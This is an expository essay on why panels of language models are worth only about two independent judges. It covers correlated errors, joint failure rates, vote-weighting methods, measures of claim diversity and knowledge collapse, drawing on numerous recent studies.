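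Language models show a similar pattern when they estimate numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 small, openly available models to 529 questions asking for rough estimates. They measured errors in powers of ten. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so 30 answers from that model were worth 1.1 independent answers. The correlation between answers from different models was 0.59, which would make 30 answers worth 1.65.

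Every model also overestimated on average, although for five of the 15 the bias was too small to distinguish from zero. Averaging across the models did not reduce this bias, but would have made it nearly four times smaller if the models' biases had been independent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors in one model's answers to the same question were practically uncorrelated. Each answer was an independent draw around the model's usual estimate, but that estimate was often far from the truth. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers to each question had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

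### Why two effective votes are not two voters

The effective number of judges does not determine how often a majority vote will be right. Two large panels can have the same member accuracy and the same correlations between members, yet differ greatly in how often their majorities are right.

In the earlier example where 60% of problems are easy, each voter is right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of a very large panel is right only 60% of the time. Phi between any two of those voters is 0.286, so the panel can never be worth more than 3.5 independent judges.

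Suppose the members of another panel are also right 70% of the time, but they all repeat one member's answer on 28.6% of questions and judge independently on the rest. Phi is again 0.286 and the limit is again 3.5 judges, but the majority of a very large panel is now right 91% of the time. A majority of three equally accurate independent voters would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. Neither panel therefore behaves like three or four independent voters. Li and colleagues likewise warn that their effective numbers are not limits on the error of a majority vote.

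Deriving a limit on a panel's accuracy requires further assumptions about how the errors arise. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) assume that each model has a hidden quantity, partly shared with the other models, and errs when that quantity falls below a threshold. They prove that the panel's error then stays above a fixed floor however many models join, even with the best possible method of combining their answers. For example, if each model is wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions and the hidden quantities correlate at 0.4, even a very large panel's majority vote will be wrong about 20% of the time.

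### Kohli's nine judges

Kohli's panel had nine models: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On the thousand sentence pairs, phi ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across the 36 pairs of judges and averaged 0.391. The effective number of judges is therefore 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31, and the eigenvalue version gave 2.16.

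The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs. Kohli then simulated judges that erred independently, to see how well they would have done. Each simulated judge confused one label with another as often as its real counterpart did, with separate rates for pairs on which people disagreed a little, a moderate amount or a lot. The simulated judges' majority was right about 94% of the time.

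A rough calculation supports this prediction. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. If they had erred independently and split their errors evenly between the two wrong labels, the most popular answer would have been right about 94.5% of the time. With only one wrong label, the figure would have been 87%. Independent judges with the same accuracy would also have been unanimously right on about 29 pairs, but the actual judges were unanimously right on 290.

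Unanimity was still informative, because 9.1% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 36.9% of the majority answers on pairs where at least one judge dissented.

The results were similar on two other sets of questions. On SNLI, which uses the same three labels, the panel was worth 2.35 judges, and the majority was right 77.7% of the time, compared with a prediction of 91.7%. On AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose which of two explanations better connects two observations, the panel was worth 2.48 judges, and the majority was right 88.7% of the time, compared with a prediction of 96.3%.

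### Changing the prompts and the panel

Kohli tried several changes that might have made the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

Using models from different developers helped little. The two pairs of judges from the same developer had an average phi of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer, the remaining seven judges were worth 1.93 independent judges.

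The panel has only two same-developer pairs, so it gives little evidence of how much a common developer matters in general. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops. It found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

Enlarging the panel had little effect, as the formula predicts. Five of the nine judges were worth 1.96 independent judges on average, or 90% of the value of all nine, and no number of judges with the same average correlation could be worth more than 2.6. Removing one judge changed the effective number by at most 0.13. In six of the nine cases, it made the majority vote more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the largest gain, 1.3 percentage points.

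The same pattern holds for newer models. Li and colleagues tested 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three kinds of question, and the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 for its panels of judges, which scored other models' answers. Correlations that high would limit the effective number of judges to about two.

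### Counting the votes differently

A majority vote counts all judges equally, so Kohli tested whether a better way of combining their answers could recover the lost accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each judge's pattern of mistakes from the judges' answers alone and weights the votes accordingly. A simpler method weights judges by their measured accuracy, and a third chooses weights to offset correlated errors. The last two need correct answers to learn the weights, so Kohli fitted them on some questions and tested them on others. The table also includes RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two replies.

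| Percentage correct | Original sentence pairs | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted to offset correlation | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted if independent | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

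The first two alternatives to majority voting never closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Offsetting the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI. Dawid–Skene is particularly weak here because it estimates each judge's reliability from agreement, and shared mistakes count as agreement.

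Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The table therefore doesn't support Kohli's general conclusion that no weighting can extract a third independent opinion from about 2.2 votes' worth of information. The effective number describes an equal-weight average and doesn't limit what other weights could achieve. Better weights are hard to find in practice, because nobody can identify the best judge without some correct answers, and a judge chosen because it did best on these questions may owe part of its lead to luck.

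A panel with a low effective number can still outperform its best member. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* had a mean error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed each configuration alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič, by contrast, found no mixture of models that improved on the most accurate one. Whether a panel beats its best member depends on how much more accurate that member is than the others and how often they share its mistakes.

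### When "wrong" means out of step with people

In the sentence-pair tests, an error is any answer that differs from the one most people chose. Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected the human labels for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). Except in AlphaNLI, they deliberately picked pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. When they gave the pairs behind Kohli's main test to a hundred new annotators, the majority answer changed for 32% of the pairs. For one SNLI pair, annotators judged whether a description of a person gliding with a huge parachute implied that the person was "falling to safety". Fifty thought it did, and fifty thought this might or might not be true.

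If all nine models favour one reasonable reading of such a pair and slightly more people favour the other, all nine count as wrong. This alone could produce a low effective number. Suppose that on 15% of questions nine judges share a reasonable reading that most people reject, and that on the remaining, clear questions each judge errs independently a fifth of the time. Each judge would appear to be wrong 32% of the time, phi would be 0.375, and the formula would give 2.25 effective judges. That is almost exactly Kohli's result, although these judges' real mistakes are independent.

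The actual panel can't have been so extreme a case. In that case, all nine judges would have been marked wrong on at least 150 pairs in a thousand, but they were all wrong on only 51. Ambiguity does seem to explain some of these, since on 22 of the 51 no answer had the support of half the annotators. Kohli also looked separately at the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of annotators agreed. The panel was worth 2.67 judges there, more than before but still far from nine.

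Li and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the share of models that chose each answer with the share of people who chose it. They then worked out how many people, picked at random for each question, would match the full set of human answers as closely as the 32 models did. The models were equivalent to 2.3 people on the original kind of sentence pair, 3.4 on AlphaNLI and 3.8 on SNLI. Matching the spread of the errors instead gave 4.2 to 6.5 people, so even this measure depends on what the panel is used for.

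### Did the test account for difficulty?

Even unconnected judges will make correlated errors if some questions are harder for everyone. Kohli tried to account for this by using human disagreement as a measure of difficulty. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap in accuracy when the questions were sorted into three levels of disagreement, and 13.5% with ten levels. In another test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of the same level. This kept the judge's error rate at each level but removed any other link between its errors and those of the other judges, and the average phi fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

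These tests show that human disagreement cannot explain most of the correlation. They can't rule out difficulty in general, because a sentence pair that people find easy may be hard for every model. People's disagreement about a pair correlated at only 0.30 with the models' disagreement. Jo and colleagues had the opposite problem. They estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so any mistake common to all the models looked like a hard question. The cause of the correlation therefore remains uncertain, but someone who sees only nine matching answers faces the same risk of error whatever the cause.

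### A generous comparison with people

Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the three sets of questions, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli simulated these people by drawing ten labels at random from all the human answers to each question, so no simulated person has habits or blind spots that carry over from one question to the next. Ten colleagues with the same training might share more mistakes than the simulated people did.

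People also had an advantage in the scoring because their own majority defined the correct answer, so a large enough group of them would be right by definition. Careless mistakes could also raise their effective number, because random errors weaken the correlation between judges without making anyone more accurate. For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič do not treat a low correlation as evidence of useful diversity.

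Studies of real experts have found high correlations. Broomell and Budescu cite values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its annual sales of advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, had an average correlation of 0.60. That is the correlation between their forecasts, not between their errors. Good forecasts correlate partly because they follow the truth, so the formula can't be applied to this figure to conclude that the thirteen were worth 1.6 independent judges. The study does show that the judgements of people with the same information can be far more alike than those of annotators drawn at random.

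### The test on preferences

RewardBench partly addresses the objection about ambiguity, because its correct answers do not come from a divided vote among a hundred annotators. On 1,000 of its questions, the nine judges had an average phi of 0.44 and were worth 1.99 independent judges. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.5%. All nine judges tended to favour the reply labelled A, despite an instruction not to, so a shared bias may have contributed to the correlation. Kohli notes that the sentence-pair tests could not have this problem.

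Mistakes in the answer key could still inflate the correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong and nine judges independently chose the worse reply 6% of the time, phi would be about 0.35 and the formula would give only 2.4 votes for the panel. However, the actual majority disagreed with the labels on 7.3% of the questions, so wrong labels could explain all of its apparent mistakes only if at least 7.3% of the labels were wrong.

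## When every source fails at once

The effective number of judges describes how much a panel's average varies, but not how often every member is wrong on the same question. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of the thousand sentence pairs, so their joint failure rate, β, was 5.1%.

A majority vote, a weighted vote and a rule that picks one model for each question all return an answer that some member gave. No member gave the right answer on those 51 pairs, so all of these methods fail there, and their accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, here 94.9%. A method would reach that figure only if it picked a correct member whenever there was one. It can therefore gain at most the best member's error rate minus β over that member. Kohli's best judge was wrong on 28.2% of the pairs, so the largest possible gain was 23.1 points, but the majority vote gained only 0.2.

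This limit is older than language models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) applies it to them and argues that developers should measure β directly, because it can't be inferred from correlations between pairs of models.

### Three sources with identical correlations

Suppose three sources are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three err independently, the eight possible patterns of right and wrong are equally likely, so all three fail together 1/8 of the time.

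Now suppose that the number of errors among the three sources is even on every question. Either none of them is wrong or two are, which can happen in three ways. If these four patterns are equally likely, each source is wrong in two of them, or half the time. Each pair is wrong together in one of the four, which matches the 1/4 that independence would give (1/2 × 1/2), but all three are never wrong together.

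If the number of errors is always odd, either one source errs alone, which accounts for three of the four patterns, or all three err together. Each source is still wrong half the time and each pair still fails together 1/4 of the time, but now all three fail together 1/4 of the time. Chen uses the even and odd cases to prove that pairwise correlations do not determine β.

| Errors | All three wrong | Majority wrong | A unanimous yes-or-no answer is right |
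|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1/8 | 1/2 | Half the time |
| Always an even number | 0 | 3/4 | Always |
| Always an odd number | 1/4 | 1/4 | Never |

Phi is 0 for every pair in all three cases, and the effective number of judges is always three. On yes-or-no questions, the sources are also unanimous a quarter of the time in each case. The dependence in the even and odd cases appears only when we consider all three sources together. Knowing whether each of two sources is right is enough to work out whether the third is, although one source alone gives no clue about another.

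Oddly, the majority does best where joint failure is most common. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives an exact formula for three sources that explains why:

majority's error rate = 3 × (average share of questions on which a pair is wrong together) − 2β

A majority vote is lost once two of three sources are wrong, so a third error on the same question does no further harm. For a given overlap between pairs, the majority does better if the shared errors fall on the same few questions. So β limits how well an ideal chooser could do, but a low β does not mean that a vote will do well.

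When sources are more accurate, the majority's accuracy can vary less, but pairwise correlations still don't determine it. If three sources are each right 80% of the time and phi is 0.25 for every pair, their majority could be right from 76% to 92% of the time. The low figure applies if all three never fail together, and the high figure if they all fail together on 8% of questions.

### Sixty-seven models on one mathematics test

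Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model answered, which gives a β of 5.2%. No vote among them could therefore score above 94.8%, while the best single model scored 83.6%. If the models had erred independently, they would all have failed together on fewer than one question in a million, even if each had been wrong 80% of the time.

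Chen then calculated how many joint failures the pairwise correlations would predict. The first calculation used the same kind of model as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, in which a source errs when a partly shared hidden quantity falls below a threshold. It predicted a β of 2.1%, or about seven questions instead of 17. A second calculation, which fitted a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, predicted 2.3%.

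These calculations need the correlation between the hidden quantities, which averaged 0.78, rather than phi, which averaged 0.53. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used phi by mistake. It predicted a β of 0.16%, which made joint failures look 32 times as common as predicted instead of about 2.5 times.

Chen attributes the remaining gap to questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose 5% of questions are like this, and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of questions, and ten all fail on almost exactly 5%. Adding more models cannot lower the rate below 5%. Under the hidden-quantity model, each language model has some chance of answering any question correctly, so β falls towards zero as the group grows. The two accounts can therefore give identical predictions for pairs but very different ones for large groups. Chen found this pattern in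 random subsets of the 67 models, where the predictions fell further short as the subsets grew.

Seventeen is a small count, however, so the 95% interval for β is wide, running from 3.0% to 8.1%. Joint failures could plausibly be 1.7 to 3.4 times as common as the first calculation predicted. Other tests point the same way, but with even fewer cases. All 67 models failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and all 18 models in a programming test failed on 5 of 63 problems.

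Chen also left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. A group can't fail together more often than its best member fails, as Gorbett and colleagues point out for pairs, so a stronger model could lower the rate. *SAT* (2026), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, reports that the small model Qwen3-4B scores 95.0% on MATH-500 when it reasons at length, 11 points above the best model in Chen's group. Adding such a model would lower β if it solved any of the 17 problems. The 5.2% therefore applies only to this group of models, and a group with stronger reasoners would probably fail together less often.

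### The same questions with and without options

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found questions that every model got wrong only when the multiple-choice options were removed. With the options, at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 questions. When 18 models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%, with an interval from 6.2% to 22.0%. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

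Chen concludes that the format of a question, rather than its subject, determines whether joint failures appear. Lucky guesses probably explain much of this. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 99.4% of the time. So a β near zero on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that any model knew the answers.

The size of the effect depends on how the answers are marked. Five language models judged the written answers, and Chen used their majority verdict. Only 3 of the 79 questions would have counted as joint failures if one judge's approval had been enough, and 19 would have if all five had needed to approve.

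Faulty questions can also inflate β, because a wrong answer key counts every model that answers correctly as failing. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore has experts sort apparent failures into model errors, marking errors and test errors. If all the models disagree with the key, that is a reason to check it but not proof that it is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three GPQA-Diamond questions on which models had disagreed with the key, and found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one of them.

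### Different models or one model again

Chen also tested whether a vote among different models beats a vote among repeated answers from the single best model. To stop differences in accuracy from deciding the result, Chen chose six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models, so three answers were worth about 1.6 independent judges, while errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated answers, which made three worth about 1.2.

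With three answers on each side, the different models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 divisions of the data, and the different models were more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. On MATH-500, where different models' errors correlated at 0.59, their advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

The advantage disappears when accuracy is not matched. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the majority vote was 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on a mixture of easier tests. Variety can make a vote more accurate, but usually not by enough to make up for much weaker members.

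### Why a vote can miss an answer the group holds

In Chen's mathematics test, joint failures made up almost a third of the best model's errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* describes 15 models that rarely all failed on the same question. At least one was right on 98.4% of 305 four-option questions, so β was only 1.6%. But the majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right alone.

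Fifteen models guessing blindly would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, slightly more often than these models did. Some of the right answers that the vote missed may therefore have been luck, though the benchmark interprets them as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answers. Three of the five joint failures were also not clearly the models' fault. One question depended on a document missing from the prompt, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

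A vote gets a question wrong when more models choose one wrong option than choose the right one. Suppose the five best of 15 models are right but the other ten all choose the same wrong option, so the right answer loses by ten votes to five. If the ten had split as evenly as possible among the three wrong options, none of those options would have received more than four votes, and the right answer would have won. In the Colombian test, the models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option, and the weakest model was right on only 57.7% of questions.

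Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculate how much agreement among wrong answers can affect a vote. In their example, a model answers a question 16 times, and each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, a 60% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance of producing no answer. The right answer appears at least once 99.7% of the time. If every wrong attempt gives the same answer, the right answer wins the vote only 7.4% of the time. If wrong attempts are spread evenly over 32 different answers, it wins 88.7% of the time. The model's accuracy and the chance that all 16 attempts fail are the same in both cases.

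More attempts may therefore produce the right answer without making it the most common one. Li and Li examined Llama-3-70B's stored answers to mathematics problems. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 80.0% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the most common answer stayed near 60%.

Kim found the same gap in trios of different models on three tests. In every trio, the best member got at least one question wrong that another member got right. Yet the majority beat the best member in only 10% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 5% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.6% on a test that required combining facts from several documents. The two weaker members can correct the best one only when both are right, and they outvoted its correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones.

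Doing better than a vote requires a way to tell which answer to trust. Chen tried four programs that chose a model after reading the question. The most successful closed 9% of the gap between the best model and the ceiling, which could easily be chance. Another, itself a language model, sent every question to the best model.

Knowing each model's accuracy can help more when the models' accuracies differ greatly. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) analysed seven older models whose accuracy ranged from 63.2% to 95.3%. The most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, although at least one model was right on 99.8% of questions. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy on other questions raised the result to 96.2%. This closed two-thirds of the gap between the unweighted vote and the 99.8% ceiling, but was only 0.9 points better than the best model alone.

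Checking the answers themselves can be more effective. In one of Li and Li's experiments, a model had to sort a list of words. A simple program discarded any answer that did not contain exactly the words in the list, which raised the vote's accuracy from 74.2% to 92.2%. The program couldn't sort the words, but it removed many of the wrong answers that had been winning the vote.

### Answers that no member gave

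The ceiling of 1 − β applies only to methods that choose among the members' answers. An average can be right when every estimate is wrong, as when one person guesses 80, another guesses 120 and the truth is 100. Pooling repeated answers from different models can occasionally do the same. If one model usually gives answer X and another usually gives Z, but both often give the correct answer Y, Y can win the combined vote. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, studied pairs drawn from ten models and found that this happened too rarely to matter.

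A model can also read the group's answers and write a new one. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a small model four of its own earlier solutions to competition mathematics problems. When all four were wrong, the model reached the right answer 15.5% of the time, which a vote among the four could not have done. But when it tried the same problems again without seeing the four solutions, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Reading the wrong solutions therefore seems to have made it less accurate, and its successes are not evidence that it combined the good parts of failed attempts.

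When exactly one of the four solutions was right, the model that read them was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for a vote. When at least two were right, the vote scored 96.0% and the model 88.7%, although that difference could be due to chance. These results come from one model and 60 problems. They suggest that reading the answers is most useful when a right answer is present but would lose the vote.

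## How diversity of content differs from independence of judgement

The more varied a group's answers are, the better the chance that one of them is right. But answers can vary even when their sources aren't independent, and independent sources can give similar answers.

Ten thermometers from different factories, each calibrated separately, may all show 21°C in the same room. The ten readings amount to one claim, so their epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims in a body of answers, is as low as it can be. Their agreement is still strong evidence, because for the reading to be wrong, all ten would have had to go wrong separately by the same amount. Conversely, someone who asks one language model ten times how many piano tuners work in Chicago may get ten different numbers, the most diversity ten answers can have. If the numbers all scatter around one mistaken estimate, as Fortuna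 and Bertalanič found with small models, they provide little more evidence than a single answer.

Many researchers also use the word "diversity" for independence. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of groups of models as forecasters, defines diversity as weakly correlated errors "rather than mere spread among the estimates". Measuring diversity in this sense requires the true answers, but anyone can count distinct claims without them.

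### An effective number of claims

A plain count of distinct claims gives a claim that appears once the same weight as one that appears a thousand times. Ecologists, who face the same problem with rare and common species, use an effective number instead:

effective number of claims = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each claim's share of the total, and the sum runs over all the distinct claims. The quantity in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next claim. Suppose a body of answers contains four claims, with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The common claim contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.23, for a total of 0.94. The effective number of claims is exp(0.94), or about 2.6. If each claim had a share of 25%, the entropy would be 1.39 and the effective number would be 4.

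This number, called the Hill–Shannon diversity, has little in common with the effective number of judges. The ten thermometers have a Hill–Shannon diversity of one claim, but they count as ten independent judges.

The result also depends on what one counts. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They called this sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and used another model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest mentioned sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and many other things. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but 132 of the answers offered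 several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar the answers were, using a score that is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both answers responded to the same prompt. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Nobody had given people the same prompts, so it is unclear whether people would have been more original. Even complete sameness would not show that the models make the same mistakes, because no metaphor for time is the correct one.

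### Counting the claims of 27 models

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, since revised) applied the effective number to factual claims. The study tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The 155 topics included general ones, such as nuclear weapons, and historical events and public figures from 12 countries. For every topic, each model responded to the same 200 requests, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. It responded once from memory and once when given relevant passages from web pages, a method called retrieval. This produced 1.7 million responses.

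A language model then split the responses, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million single claims. To group claims with the same meaning, Wright and colleagues used a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the same task that Kohli gave the nine judges. Two claims went in the same group if each implied the other. In an automated check, about 14% of the ungrouped claims tested should have been in a group.

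To compare the models fairly, Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage, the share of a model's output that the claims found so far account for. Coverage is low when many claims have turned up only once. They then cut the samples down to the lowest coverage that any model had reached. Samples of equal size would have been unfair, because a thousand claims might include everything a repetitive model produces on a topic but only a small part of what a more varied model produces.

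In every family except Qwen, newer models tended to make more varied claims. GPT-5 was the most diverse, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic. The first 40 results of a Google search for the topic's name contained 3,110 effective claims, nearly 19% more. The true gap is probably wider, because the search sample had lower coverage than the models' samples. Retrieval added about 660 effective claims to an average of 940. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest this is because larger models memorise more and so give more uniform answers.

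They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For topics from five of eight countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was not true for any country. Someone who asks in English about an event in one of those five countries is therefore more likely to get the English account than the local-language one.

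These figures measure the range of claims in the answers, not how often the answers disagree. "The Berlin Wall went up in 1961" and "the Berlin Wall came down in 1989" count as two distinct claims, although both are true. A single thorough author could score highly, and 40 web pages may have copied much of their material from one another, as Dong's bookstores did. False claims also count, so if small models invent more details, that alone could make them look more diverse. Wright and colleagues agree that diversity has to be considered alongside accuracy.

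### Knowledge collapse

Researchers worry about low diversity partly because diversity may keep shrinking over time. People could come to get their information through AI models that pass on an ever narrower part of what humans know, a process Andrew Peterson calls knowledge collapse. Developers could speed this up by training new models on text that earlier models wrote. In experiments, a model trained repeatedly on its own output gets steadily worse.

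Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different models would degrade less than one when trained repeatedly on model-written text. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own share and then wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled each group's output, divided it equally among the group's members for the next round of training, and repeated this for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted a fixed set of original Wikipedia passages.

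A single model did best at first, because it had all the data. Its predictions then got worse quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and for models almost three times as large it was 16 after ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round slowed the decline but hardly changed the best number.

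Making the output more varied was no substitute for having different models. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. At the highest temperature that Hodel and West tried, the groups with more models did much worse. They suggest that different models help because one model can still learn from text that offers nothing new to the model that wrote it. Splitting the data also means that each model trains on a smaller amount of bad text once quality has fallen, but in further tests the amount of data could not explain the results by itself. Adding more models trained on similar data did not prevent the decline.

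The models in this experiment were far smaller than the systems people use. They had 125 to 350 million adjustable weights, while the largest current models probably have trillions. Predicting Wikipedia passages well is also not the same as making true or varied claims. Hodel and West measured diversity with the same entropy formula but applied it to models rather than claims. Because every model had equal weight, the result was just the number of models, regardless of how much they differed.

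### How different viewpoints catch errors

Variety among sources may help in a way that independence alone does not. The philosopher Jack Wright (not the Wright of the study of claims) rejected Dellsén's proof that more autonomous experts are more reliable. He argued instead that a group that examines a hypothesis from more relevant critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it if it is false, because someone is more likely to notice the flaw. He calls this critical triangulation. For example, a macroeconomist from the US Federal Reserve, an experimental economist and a sociologist can test a prediction about how a policy will affect long-term unemployment in more ways than three Federal Reserve macroeconomists can.

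These experts can work together. If the sociologist explains why a rival hypothesis fails and the others see that the argument is sound, all three may reach a right answer that none could have reached alone. Their conclusions then depend more on one another, but are also more reliable.

Wright's deliberately modest conclusion is that a group with more viewpoints accepts fewer false hypotheses but probably also agrees less often in general, so what it does accept isn't always more likely to be true. For example, suppose a group accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, then admits a new member who can veto anything the others would have accepted.

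| What the new member vetoes | True hypotheses accepted | False hypotheses accepted | Bayes factor of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| A quarter of the true, three-quarters of the false | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Half of each | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Half of the true, a quarter of the false | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |

Every veto reduces the number of false hypotheses the group accepts. But a member who objects at random adds nothing to the value of the group's agreement, and one who objects to truths more often than to falsehoods lowers it. New viewpoints can therefore add errors as well as remove them. If the group votes instead, weaker members can outvote a better one, as in Chen's trios of models.

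Different methods can also contradict one another. Heesen and colleagues argued in 2019 that a scientist who doesn't know which method to trust should use several. Trpin replies in *Against methodological gambling* that their approach makes the scientist gamble on an answer when the results conflict. He calculates that scientists do better on average if they use several methods but withhold judgement when the results disagree.

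There is some evidence that language models also benefit from different viewpoints. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of models discuss tasks such as reviewing research papers, detecting hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent and forecasting sports results. Discussion helped groups drawn from three model families, but not groups of copies of one model. This fits Wright's argument, although models from different families also tend to share fewer mistakes, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of new objections from that of greater independence.

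Discussion can also reduce a group's initial variety of opinion. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), AI agents lost 44% of their diversity of opinion over repeated rounds even when they worked alone. Agents that could see one another's opinions lost more and ended with more extreme views. An observer who sees only the final consensus may be seeing one opinion repeated many times.

### Do people who consult the same model become more alike?

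If millions of people ask the same few models for advice, their judgements may lose independence too. The advice can make each person more accurate while making the average of their judgements less accurate. Suppose ten people independently estimate a distance, with no overall bias and a typical error of 20 kilometres. Their average will typically be off by about 6 kilometres. Now each of them consults a model whose estimate is 30 kilometres too high, and moves halfway towards it. This halves each person's own error but adds a shared error of 15 kilometres. The typical individual error falls to 18 kilometres, so everyone had good reason to take the advice. But the shared error doesn't average out, so the crowd's average is now typically off by about 15 kilometres, more than twice the original error.

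If the model had been right, the same convergence would have improved both the individual estimates and the average. A narrower range of opinion is therefore not enough to show that people have become less independent. People can also become less independent without the range narrowing. If the advice had raised every estimate by 15 kilometres, the estimates would have been as varied as before but would all have shared the same error.

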